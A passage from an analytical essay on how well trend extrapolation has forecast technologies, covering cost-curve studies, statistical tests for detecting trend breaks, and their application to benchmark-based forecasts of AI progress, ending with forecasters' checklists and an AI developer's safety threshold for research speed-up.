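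The agency can say in its defense that its main scenario projected what would follow from policies governments had adopted or announced, and that it did not claim this was the most likely future. That excuses a miss in any one year, when a government might have passed an unexpected subsidy, but it is a weak excuse for missing in the same direction for more than 15 years, because by then the agency could have noticed that governments usually adopt new policies. Growth also depended on panels becoming cheaper as factories made more of them, which continued when several European governments cut their subsidies.

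The problem was therefore visible to anyone who checked the IEA's old forecasts, and outsiders had pointed it out by 2017 at the latest. The agency's large corrections came later. In 2021 it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by more than 25% (Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'*). Its 2022 forecast for all renewables was 28% above the previous year's and 76% above the one from 2020 (Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*). Repeated predictions that AI would hit a wall have failed in a similar way, although different critics made them for different reasons.

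The agency would also have been wrong if it had simply extended the exponential. Annual additions rose from about 0.3 gigawatts in 2000 to about 17 in 2010. The same growth rate for another ten years would have given nearly 1,000 gigawatts in 2020, about seven times the true figure. Growth did slow, as the agency expected, but it stayed very fast, and the agency kept predicting that it would stop.

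### A survey of sudden jumps

Six cases picked for their interest cannot show how common breaks are. AI Impacts has tried to study one kind, the sudden jump upward, more systematically (AI Impacts, 2019). Researchers collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora. For each measure they studied, they calculated the earlier rate of progress and expressed a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at that rate. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and one invention raised it by 50, the jump would be worth 25 years.

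*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, in which ten events clearly each added more progress at once than another century on the old trend would have. The researchers had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) treats the result as no more than a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. An innovation's fame was a poor guide to whether it produced a jump. Penicillin, for instance, did not produce even a ten-year jump in progress against US syphilis deaths.

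By this measure, the arrival of reasoning models was not a notable jump, since it added only about nine months of progress at once. A ten-year jump at the old pace would have been 60 points, more than the whole rise from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. A search for single jumps also misses the steeper slope that followed and downward breaks like the one in clock speed. The survey therefore tests the claim that sudden leaps never happen, but it doesn't measure how often slopes change.

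### What the cases have in common

| Trend | What it depended on | Who could see a change coming | When others noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Voltage falling as transistors shrank | Chip engineers, from 1974 | Nearly two years after the bend in 2003 |
| Transistors per chip | Solutions to each obstacle on the roadmap | Everyone, but the wall forecast for 2003 to 2005 did not stop it | |
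| Airliner speed | Faster planes paying for themselves | Airlines and governments, by the early 1970s | During the 1970s |
| Drugs approved per dollar | A growing stock of good drugs, among other things | Probably nobody with confidence | Some years after the low around 2010 |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | Everyone using the same method | Laboratories buying new machines, from 2005 | By 2010, about two years after the drop |
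| Solar capacity added each year | Panels getting cheaper | Anyone who compared old forecasts with results | By 2017, at least for the forecasting error |

When technology trends broke, the people who knew early usually worked directly with the condition the trend depended on. Chip engineers measured leakage current, and laboratory managers read the catalogues of sequencing machines. People who watched only the headline number typically found out about two years late. In AI, the equivalent insiders are engineers who see non-public training runs, and some of the most useful evidence is in reports that companies redact.

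Insiders were good at identifying obstacles but worse at predicting whether those obstacles would stop progress. Gelsinger understood the heat problem as well as anyone and still forecast clock speeds at least five times too high, while the roadmap's editors were too pessimistic about transistors. A forecaster probably could not have avoided both mistakes simply by trusting experts more or by trusting them less. Asking what kind of obstacle each technology faced would have helped. Thermodynamics caused the leakage, the insulator problem required finding a suitable material, and too few people wanted to pay for Concorde.

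The trends people cared about also continued after the measured ones ended. Clock speeds stalled, but chips with many cores kept increasing the total amount of calculation, and they turned out to suit neural networks very well. A forecaster who saw clock speeds stall in 2004 and concluded that computing had hit a wall would have been badly wrong about the next 20 years.

These lessons deserve some suspicion because the outcomes are already known, and hindsight makes it easy to pick out the condition that mattered from the dozens that might have. The lesson about leakage is more reliable, since Dennard and colleagues described the problem in print decades before it stopped Dennard scaling. Scannell's group offered its explanations of Eroom's law after 60 years of decline, and other explanations might fit as well.

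The conclusion also depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Someone who expects AI progress to stall can accurately cite Concorde and the 4-gigahertz Pentium, while someone who expects it to continue can just as accurately cite Moore's law and solar panels. Both lists leave out trends that continued uneventfully for 30 years and then faded, because few people write about them. Estimating how often extrapolation works would require a sample of trends chosen without knowing how they turned out.

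## How well extrapolation has worked across many technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues came fairly close to such a sample in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected every suitable cost record they could find, then forecast the later costs in each record using only its earlier data. The records covered 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminum and beer. Each gave the inflation-adjusted unit cost and annual production over 10 to 39 years.

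### Six rules for falling costs

The two best-known rules are Moore's and Wright's:

Moore: cost = B × e^(−rt)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time in years, x is the total number of units made so far, and B, r and w are constants that differ between technologies. Moore's rule is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under the other rule, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying airplane costs, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. People often explain this as learning by doing.

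Nagy and colleagues compared the rules by hindcasting, the same kind of test Epoch AI gave its eight curves. They fitted each rule to the data before a given year, forecast every later year, and repeated this from each new starting year, which gave 37,745 forecast errors in all.

| Rule | What cost depends on | Forecasting result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Total production so far | Best overall |
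| Wright, lagged | Total production up to the year before | About as good as Wright |
| Moore | The date | Close behind, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and the total so far | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | The date and total production | Fitted the past well and forecast badly |

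Forecasts were typically off by about 9% one year ahead, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years, and by a factor of nearly three after twenty. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. The Nordhaus rule's forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

### Why the date predicts as well as production

Moore's rule depends only on time, yet it nearly matches Wright's, which depends on production. This is because the two rules are the same if production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If production x grows as e^(gt), Moore's rule becomes Wright's with w = r/g. In nearly all 62 records, production did grow roughly exponentially, and the measured values of w were close to r/g.

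The two rules give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose cost has been falling at a rate r of 0.10 a year while production grew at a rate g of 0.30, so w is one third. If production growth then halves, Wright's rule predicts that cost will fall half as fast. After ten years, cost would be 61% of its starting level by Wright's rule and 37% by Moore's. Nagy and colleagues could not say which would be right, because their data included too few cases where production departed from exponential growth. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's rule was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and that when one rule missed badly, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction.

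The capability trend in AI is a Moore-type rule. The past success of such rules comes almost entirely from periods when producers expanded at a steady rate, so it is not evidence that AI progress would continue at the same pace if compute grew more slowly.

### Why errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of Moore's rule should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that every year it moves by a steady amount plus a random shock. The argument goes like this:

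1. Call the steady yearly change μ and the standard deviation of the shocks K.
2. Over the next τ years the shocks add up. The variances of independent shocks also add, so together they contribute τK² to the variance of the forecast error.
3. The forecaster does not know μ and has to estimate it as the average of the m yearly changes on record. That average has a variance of K²/m.
4. A mistake in the slope grows in proportion to distance, so after τ years it contributes τ² × K²/m.
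5. Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the two contributions add:

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

In short-range forecasts, most of the error comes from new shocks. When τ equals m, so that the forecaster extends a trend for as long as it has already run, half of the error variance comes from not knowing the slope. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the slope contributes more than the shocks do.

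In a random walk, a shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest observation. Nagy and colleagues had instead assumed that costs return to a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially at short range. The choice affects AI forecasts too. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models in November 2026, so a random-walk forecast for late 2027 would be about 6 points higher than one that returns to the line, or about five months of progress. Some of the 6 points may be measurement error, which wouldn't carry forward, so a forecast between the two seems sensible.

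### Predicted and actual errors

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts that each used only six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicted, but they were roughly twice as large as predicted.

The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but in the data successive shocks tended to go in the same direction, so a year of unusually fast progress often preceded another. Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every forecast distance, and the spread of errors had the predicted shape. Beyond 11 years there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

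The match is a little less impressive because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to produce it. Their estimates of θ from the individual records averaged only about 0.25. The higher value may compensate for other faults in the model, such as not allowing for trends that change slope. Still, a single adjustable number could easily have failed to fit all 20 distances at once.

### Ten observations, extended two years and ten

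Suppose an analyst has ten yearly observations of a cost, which give nine yearly changes, so m is 9. The drift is −0.10 a year and K is 0.15, the values Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels. The current cost is 100.

| | Two years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 82 | 37 |
| 95% interval, independent shocks | 48 to 141 | 8 to 180 |
| 95% interval, correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) | 43 to 156 | 4 to 303 |

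With independent shocks, the term τ + τ²/m is 2 + 4/9, or 2.4, at two years and 10 + 100/9, or 21.1, at ten. The standard deviation of the error is K times the square root of this term, which is 0.23 at two years and 0.69 at ten. The analyst multiplies the standard deviation by 2.31 rather than the usual 1.96 because nine changes give only a rough estimate of K. The adjusted formula in the last row is approximate for a record this short.

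The ten-year interval includes a tripling of the cost, even though the cost has been falling for a decade. A longer record narrows the interval considerably. With 33 yearly changes, as solar panels had in 2013, it would run from 8 to 162. Farmer and Lafond used that solar record to estimate a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Applying the formula to AI

METR's time-horizon series covers about seven years, and the steeper trend that began with reasoning models covers two. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error as a multiple of K, the size of a typical year's shock, and ignores correlation between shocks.

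| Length of record | Two years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Two years | 2.0 | 7.7 |

With only two years of data, using monthly observations would improve the estimate of K if monthly shocks were well behaved, but it wouldn't improve the estimate of the slope. The average change depends only on the first and last points, which are two years apart however often the data are sampled.

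Anyone who uses the formula for AI also has to assume that the slope is constant. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more of each record, up to 16 yearly changes, as one would expect if each technology had its own steady rate. But AI's trend steepened in 2024. Forecasters who use only the data since then have a very short record, and they accept that the slope can change, which contradicts the formula's assumption.

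AI is also improving faster than any technology in the sample. The fastest of the 53 was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year on average. A time horizon that grows tenfold a year is comparable to a cost that falls by 90% a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies were also more erratic, with K at roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. If that held for the time horizon, an ordinary shock would multiply or divide a year's growth by about six. METR's series has not looked that erratic so far. Either the relationship does not extend to such speeds or a large slowdown has not happened yet.

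An inflation-adjusted dollar means much the same from one year to the next, but nothing comparable fixes the meaning of a point on the ECI. Even with costs, Farmer and Lafond had trouble with television sets, which improved greatly while they got cheaper. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score would be much closer to the series they tested.

Their own paper shows how easy it is to extrapolate beyond what the tests cover. They noted that simply extending solar energy's growth would take it to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. With a year to go, solar is far below that. They had tested their method on costs, and said they hoped to develop a similar one for production later.

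### Scoring forecasts that people published

Another approach is to check old forecasts against what happened. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that study used 310 forecasts, and a follow-up with 1,055 also found that numerical trends and short horizons did better.

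*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined forecasts of ten years or more on subjects from population to space technology. It counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
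| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

This is weaker evidence for trend lines than it looks. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the 16% may reflect that study more than experts in general. The quantitative forecasts came from only three documents, with success rates of 68% for a NASA report, 43% for UN projections of urban population and 20% for a UN report on agriculture.

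Mullins also found almost no difference between horizons, with success rates of 33% to 36% for ten years, 11 to 20 years and longer. This is partly because the scoring rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A 30-year forecast can miss by up to nine years in either direction and still count as a success, so a forecaster whose errors grow in proportion to the horizon would score the same at every range. The result therefore does not contradict Fye and colleagues.

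Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was disappointed by this line of research. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) argues that old forecasts are often too vague to judge and rarely come with probabilities. Even the precise ones usually lack a baseline, such as a simple extension of the earlier trend, so nobody can tell whether a successful forecast was hard to make. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random-guess comparisons in Fye's or Mullins's work. The hindcasting studies are stronger evidence on this point because they test simple trend extension directly, though only for costs.

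### Energy forecasts built on the same approach

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues used probabilistic cost forecasts of this kind for solar power, wind, batteries and electrolyzers (which make hydrogen from water), after checking the method against the history of more than 50 technologies. They concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage.

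They forecast what a technology will cost if the world builds a certain amount of it. If the world builds less solar capacity than a scenario assumes and panels cost more than forecast, the cost rule may still be right. Similarly, slow growth in compute does not refute an AI forecast that is conditional on faster growth.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 test of expert judgment and of models based on Moore's and Wright's rules, covering six energy technologies. Both the experts and the models predicted slower cost reductions than actually happened. So trend rules can be too cautious even when extending a fast trend. The forecasts of Way and colleagues run for decades, so it will be many more years before anyone can score them properly.

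### Which group AI belongs to

To use a track record, a forecaster has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. One case belongs to many groups, and each group may imply a different probability. AI, for example, is an information technology, a software product, an industry with huge construction costs and, on some accounts, something without precedent.

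Information technologies have been unusually forecastable, so it matters whether AI is grouped with them. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Judges rated fewer than half of all the predictions as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, and could not explain why. But Albright's period ended in 2000, just before processor clock speeds stalled. Nagy and colleagues also mention earlier work in which information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so grouping AI with them would not justify extrapolating a straight line on a log scale.

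Most of the cost records cover technologies unlike AI. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Only four are computing or electronic hardware. A forecaster who thinks AI resembles transistors more than polyester fiber therefore has few relevant cases.

The selection also favors technologies that did well. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, and people rarely keep such records for products that failed early. This may be why production hardly ever shrinks in their data. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They chose which to remove using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Removing them probably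 does little harm to the error formula, but it makes falling costs look more dependable than they were.

Sarma and colleagues found that too few forecasts of artificial general intelligence have resolved for anyone to check their calibration, so the record of AI forecasting cannot yet settle how far to trust extrapolation. Until it can, extending the recent trend is a strong default for a year or two ahead, and someone who expects something different should have a specific reason. For ten years ahead, it is a starting point with a very wide uncertainty interval.

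Even a perfectly chosen group of technologies would not show a forecaster which trend will break next. Farmer and Lafond's data include several breaks, and the formula allows for them by widening the interval for every technology. Two technologies with the same drift, noise and length of record get the same interval. In 2002 an analyst could have applied the formula to clock speeds and transistor counts, but it would not have shown that clock speeds were the trend at risk because voltage could no longer fall.

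## Detecting a break while it is happening

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the width of a forecast interval, but no rule for when to abandon the trend line at its center. Every new model scores somewhat above or below the forecast, and most of those misses don't signal a break in the trend. Since the 1950s, statisticians have developed methods for detecting when a run of misses signals one, mainly for factories and national economies. These methods also work for AI, although the data are sparse, with only about seven new record-holders a year on the ECI.

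### Testing for a break at a known date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow described a simple test of whether a line bends at a given date. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better than chance would explain. For n data points, the statistic is

F = [(E₁ − E₂)/2] / [E₂/(n − 4)]

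E₁ is the sum of the squared misses around the single line, and E₂ is the same sum for the two lines. A large F is evidence of a break.

The test can be applied to the 13 models on Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, so that is a natural date to test. One line through all 13 scores gives an E₁ of 14.7. Splitting the list after October 2025 gives slopes of 12.7 and 17.4 points a year and an E₂ of 10.5. F is then 1.8, below the 4.3 that chance alone would exceed in 5% of cases, so the test doesn't detect a break. The pace may still have changed, because with 13 points the test would miss a change of this size more often than not.

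### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the break date beforehand. Moving the split back by one model, to just after GPT-5 in August 2025, doubles F to 3.8. Six possible dates leave at least four models on each side, and F ranges from 1.6 to 3.8 across them. An analyst who tries all six and reports the one with the highest F is more likely to get an impressive result by chance than one who tests a single date chosen in advance.

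The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 how much higher the threshold for a break should be when the date is found by searching. For a straight line fitted to a long series, with a search over the middle 70% of the dates, the F statistic has to exceed nearly 6 instead of about 3. Someone who notices a kink in a chart and then tests for a break there has also searched, by eye, and needs the higher threshold too.

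In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimize the total squared error. The analyst then adds breaks one at a time, stopping when another break improves the fit no more than searching pure noise would. The analyst must also set a minimum length for each stretch. With 13 models and at least four in each stretch, the method could find at most two breaks.

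### Adding up the misses

Chow's test and its successors look back over a finished record. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for inspectors who receive results one at a time and want to know quickly when a process has gone wrong. It uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the inspector updates after every result:

S = max(0, previous S + (forecast − score) − k)

S starts at zero, and the inspector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. Only shortfalls larger than the allowance k add to S, so small misses don't accumulate. Good results reduce S, but never below zero, so a long run of them can't offset a later decline. To watch for an upward break, the inspector swaps the forecast and the score.

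If a process drops by one standard error and stays there, an inspector who waits for a single reading three standard errors below normal will need 44 readings on average to notice. A CUSUM with k set to half a standard error and h to five standard errors needs about ten, and it gives false alarms slightly less often.

### A slowdown from 14 points a year to 6

Suppose the ECI has been rising by 14 points a year, and in January 2027, with the record at 170, the true pace falls to 6 points a year. Suppose also that each score has an error of about 1.5 points and that a new record-holder appears every two months. These assumptions are close to the real data. The 13 scores scatter around Epoch AI's line by about 1.2 points, Epoch AI's intervals for the newest models imply an error closer to 1.8, and the records have come 53 days apart on average.

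The old trend line implies a gain of 2.33 points per release, but the new pace is 1 point per release. With k set to 0.75, which is half the error, the expected figures are as follows.

| Release | Months after the slowdown | Forecast | Expected score | Shortfall | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 172.3 | 171 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 174.7 | 172 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 177.0 | 173 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
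| 4 | 8 | 179.3 | 174 | 5.3 | 10.3 |

After one release the shortfall is smaller than the usual error. When the forecaster can call it a break depends on h.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Expected alarm after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11 releases, or nearly two years | Second release, four months |
| 4.5 | 118 releases, or about 20 years | Third release, six months |
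| 6 | About 340 releases, or 56 years | Fourth release, eight months |

Raising h from 1.5 to 4.5 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays detection by two months, which seems worthwhile. At 4.5, the timing of the alarm still depends partly on luck in the scores. There is about a three-in-four chance of an alarm by the third release, and one is almost certain by the fourth. An investor who can easily reverse a decision might prefer a lower threshold than a government that would have to rewrite a law. Anyone who follows many measures needs a higher threshold, because ten separate charts at 4.5 would together produce a false alarm about every two years.

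On Epoch AI's real scores up to June 2026, S peaked at 1.7 in November 2025, after two records that were slightly lower than expected. A threshold of 1.5 would have produced a false alarm then, but a threshold of 4.5 would not have. This check is slightly biased in the method's favor because Epoch AI fitted the line to the same scores.

### What lengthens the wait

The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the old slope exactly. With an error of 1.5 points on each of 13 scores, the slope is uncertain by about 1.8 points a year either way. If the true slope had always been 13 and the forecaster used 14, S would pass 4.5 after about two years even though nothing had changed. Refitting the line after each release would avoid this false alarm, but a real slowdown would then lower the line and be partly hidden. A safer choice is to test against the lowest slope reasonably consistent with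 the old data, about 12. The expected alarm then comes at the fourth release instead of the third. The expected score would also first fall below Epoch AI's 90% interval at the fourth release, if the interval's lower edge kept rising at its late-2026 pace.

A short record makes a slowdown much harder to detect. With only five models, two months apart, the 95% range for the old slope would run from about 5 to 23 points a year. That range includes the new pace of 6, so the forecaster could not conclude that progress had slowed. Anyone who thinks the trend changed in late 2025 is in nearly this position.

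Smaller slowdowns also take longer to detect. If training compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to twofold a year, the estimates in the discussion of inputs imply that the ECI's pace would fall to about 10 points a year. The alarm would come at the fifth release, after ten months. A fall to 12 points a year would take 14 months to detect.

Irregular releases also delay detection. If one model arrives two months after the slowdown and the next arrives six months after that, the alarm still comes at the second release, but that is eight months after the slowdown instead of six.

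Plotting only record-setting models makes this worse, because a slowdown makes records rarer. At the old pace, bad luck alone would keep about one new flagship model in seven from beating its predecessor's score. At 6 points a year, that share would rise to about one in three, and the models that did set records would tend to be the lucky ones. Forecasters can avoid this by plotting the best score so far on fixed dates, whether or not it has changed.

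### An upward alarm in November 2026

The same chart run upward has already passed its threshold of 4.5. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. The model scored 174, while Epoch AI's line stood at 167.9 that day. The upward sum rose to at least 5.4, nearly all of it from that one model.

An alarm is a reason to look closer, and this one has several possible explanations. The pace may have risen, Anthropic may have made a one-off jump, Epoch AI's recent change in how it calculates the index may have shifted the newest scores, or the score may have been a fluke. The next two record-holders should help distinguish these. If the pace has doubled, they should move further from the old line, to about 11 points above it within four months. After a one-off jump or a shift in the scale, they should stay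 about 6 points above it. If the score was a fluke, they should fall back toward the line.

### Why forecasts fail

In the 1990s, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts go badly wrong. They concluded that equations of the wrong form, constants estimated from too little data, inaccurate starting figures, and chance mostly produce errors that average out or that the forecast interval already covers. The large, lasting failures came mainly from shifts in underlying conditions, above all in an average level or growth rate that the forecaster had assumed would stay constant.

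Fitting past data more closely gives little protection against such shifts. After a break, a crude rule that adapts quickly can forecast better than a carefully estimated model that keeps returning to the old average. But when data are noisy, adapting quickly makes estimates less reliable. If a forecaster estimates the current pace from two ECI scores four months apart, the standard error is 6.4 points a year, nearly as large as the slowdown in the example. With scores a year apart, it is 2.1 points a year.

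This is a good reason to watch the conditions as well as the scores. A forecaster who waits for the scores will usually learn of a slowdown six months to a year after it starts, and the scores will not show what caused it.

### Signs by when they appear

The table applies the test of naming in advance what could interfere with a trend. Its thresholds are judgment calls, and a forecaster could reasonably change any of them, but only before the data arrive.

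| When | Sign | Data | Threshold to set in advance | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading, down | Chip supply slows | Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales | Growth below twofold a year for two quarters running | A lull before a new generation of chips |
| Leading, down | A shielding arrangement ends | Export rules, government orders, financing and supply contracts | A leading developer loses chip deliveries, or large runs stop, for three months | A brief pause, or chips moved between projects |
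| Leading, down | Large runs miss predictions made from small ones | Developers' internal scaling tests | A full-sized run does no better than the forecast for half its compute | A faulty run or a changed mixture of text |
| Leading, up | Compute gets dearer while supply still grows | Rental price of one type of chip | A 20% rise over two quarters | One popular product, or delayed deliveries |
| Lagging, down or up | Several measures leave their forecasts together | ECI, METR's time horizon, and a test that developers don't train for | S above three standard errors on two measures within six months | New scoring methods, or one unusually large model |
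| Misleading, down | One benchmark saturates | Its top scores | Stop counting it once the best model passes 90% | A plateau in AI |
| Misleading, down | A release is late | Release dates | Give a silence no weight until it has lasted six months | A loss of momentum |
| Misleading, down | Companies withhold models | System cards and company statements | Mark the public series incomplete once staff use a stronger model | A slowdown |
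| Misleading, up | Researchers produce much more | Lines of code, staff surveys | Give it no weight without faster gains on a fixed set of tasks | An acceleration |

A large training run that misses the scaling law's prediction would probably be the most informative sign of a break, because it tests the law directly and leaves little to interpretation. However, outsiders almost never see the results of such runs. Chip sales are public, but they are less directly tied to what models can do.

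Late releases have misled people before. Bogaart and colleagues point out that GPT-4 held the top ECI score for a record 352 days, from March 2023 to the end of February 2024. In early 2024 a forecaster could easily have mistaken that gap for a plateau, but the reasoning models' faster trend began about six months later.

Two measures of the lagging signs should count as separate evidence only if they draw on different data. The ECI and a mathematics index share many tests, so a shift in one will usually appear in the other. A test like WeirdML adds more, because developers have not been training for it.

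Counts of researchers' output can show the right direction of change but the wrong size. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and steepened again in 2026. METR later found that progress itself had sped up about twofold, not eightfold. There can also be a delay, because new models take time to train and researchers take time to learn to use better tools. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining methods take three to six months longer to show up in scores than improvements to later training.

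### Todd's checklist

In spring 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Todd asked whether the model, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two months, was an exception or the start of an acceleration. Todd's list of five things to watch over the next three months is one of the few public attempts to name the signs of a break in advance.

Todd first asked what Mythos's METR time horizon would be at 80% success. This was a good choice because the expected answer, about 6 hours, was within the range of METR's tasks, while the expected 50% horizon, about 40 hours, was longer than any of them. It is also the only item for which Todd gave an expected figure.

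Todd's test was whether the next one or two big models would also be above the ECI trend. The next two record-holders, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, met it, at 1.6 and 0.5 points above the trend. Both gaps are about the size of ordinary error or smaller, so they are weak evidence that AI was accelerating. Neither model would have met the test if Todd had required a gap of 3 points.

The revenue question was whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year or slow toward OpenAI's three- to fourfold growth. Over one quarter, tenfold annual growth multiplies revenue by 1.8, and three- to fourfold growth multiplies it by 1.3 to 1.4, so a threshold of 1.6 would have separated the two outcomes. Todd points out that revenue is hard to fake, but its growth can slow for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities. Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain its growth in early 2026 because there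 was too little compute to serve more customers.

Todd also hoped for better estimates of how much AI helps researchers, since the available ones came mostly from surveys. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Mythos made them four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put their speed-up at 1.6 times, which Todd estimated would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had already found such answers to be poorly calibrated. Later, in October, some staff guessed that they were 12 times as fast, but METR gave this little weight, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

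Rental prices for compute historically fell by about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months. If AI workers become more valuable, companies should pay more for the chips that run them. But higher prices also mean that each developer gets less compute for its money, which could slow progress. A price rise could therefore precede an upward or a downward break, and a forecaster would need supply figures to tell which was more likely.

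The checklist had a deadline and used evidence from outside the benchmarks, but it had few thresholds and no probabilities. One of Todd's comparisons also counted the same evidence twice. Todd contrasted an outside estimate that put Mythos on the ECI trend with Anthropic's own index, which put Mythos well ahead of the trend, but a commenter pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores.

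Todd thought the most likely explanations for the Mythos result were a fluke or an unusually large training run. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also noted that the jump might be temporary if it came from extra compute. METR's later finding about training compute is evidence that a larger run doesn't fully explain the result, but there may still have been a one-off jump alongside a steeper slope.

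Another reading is that one company's break has been mistaken for the industry's. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* written after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If the whole frontier had sped up both times, it would now be moving four times as fast as before, and it isn't. Anthropic may have got large-scale reinforcement learning to work a year after OpenAI did. This fits the public scores well and would explain an acceleration without AI speeding up research. If this is right, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant from now on, whereas an acceleration driven by AI should keep building. Scores from 2027 should help to decide between the two explanations.

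### Forecasts and thresholds with numbers attached

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI timelines, did attach probabilities to its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group calculates that METR's findings imply progress is about 1.7 times as fast because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of its model had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 a probability of under 4%. Because the group had published that figure, anyone could see that its forecast had been too low. The group then moved its forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. That is a large revision to base mainly on one report, and METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would have been much less at odds with the group's old model.

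According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. But a threshold of two is hard to apply when the 95% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

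That figure is "not yet two", but for practical purposes it can be treated as two. The policy would have been easier to apply with a rule for uncertainty, such as acting once the chance of exceeding two reaches 30%. It would also help if someone outside the company did the measuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

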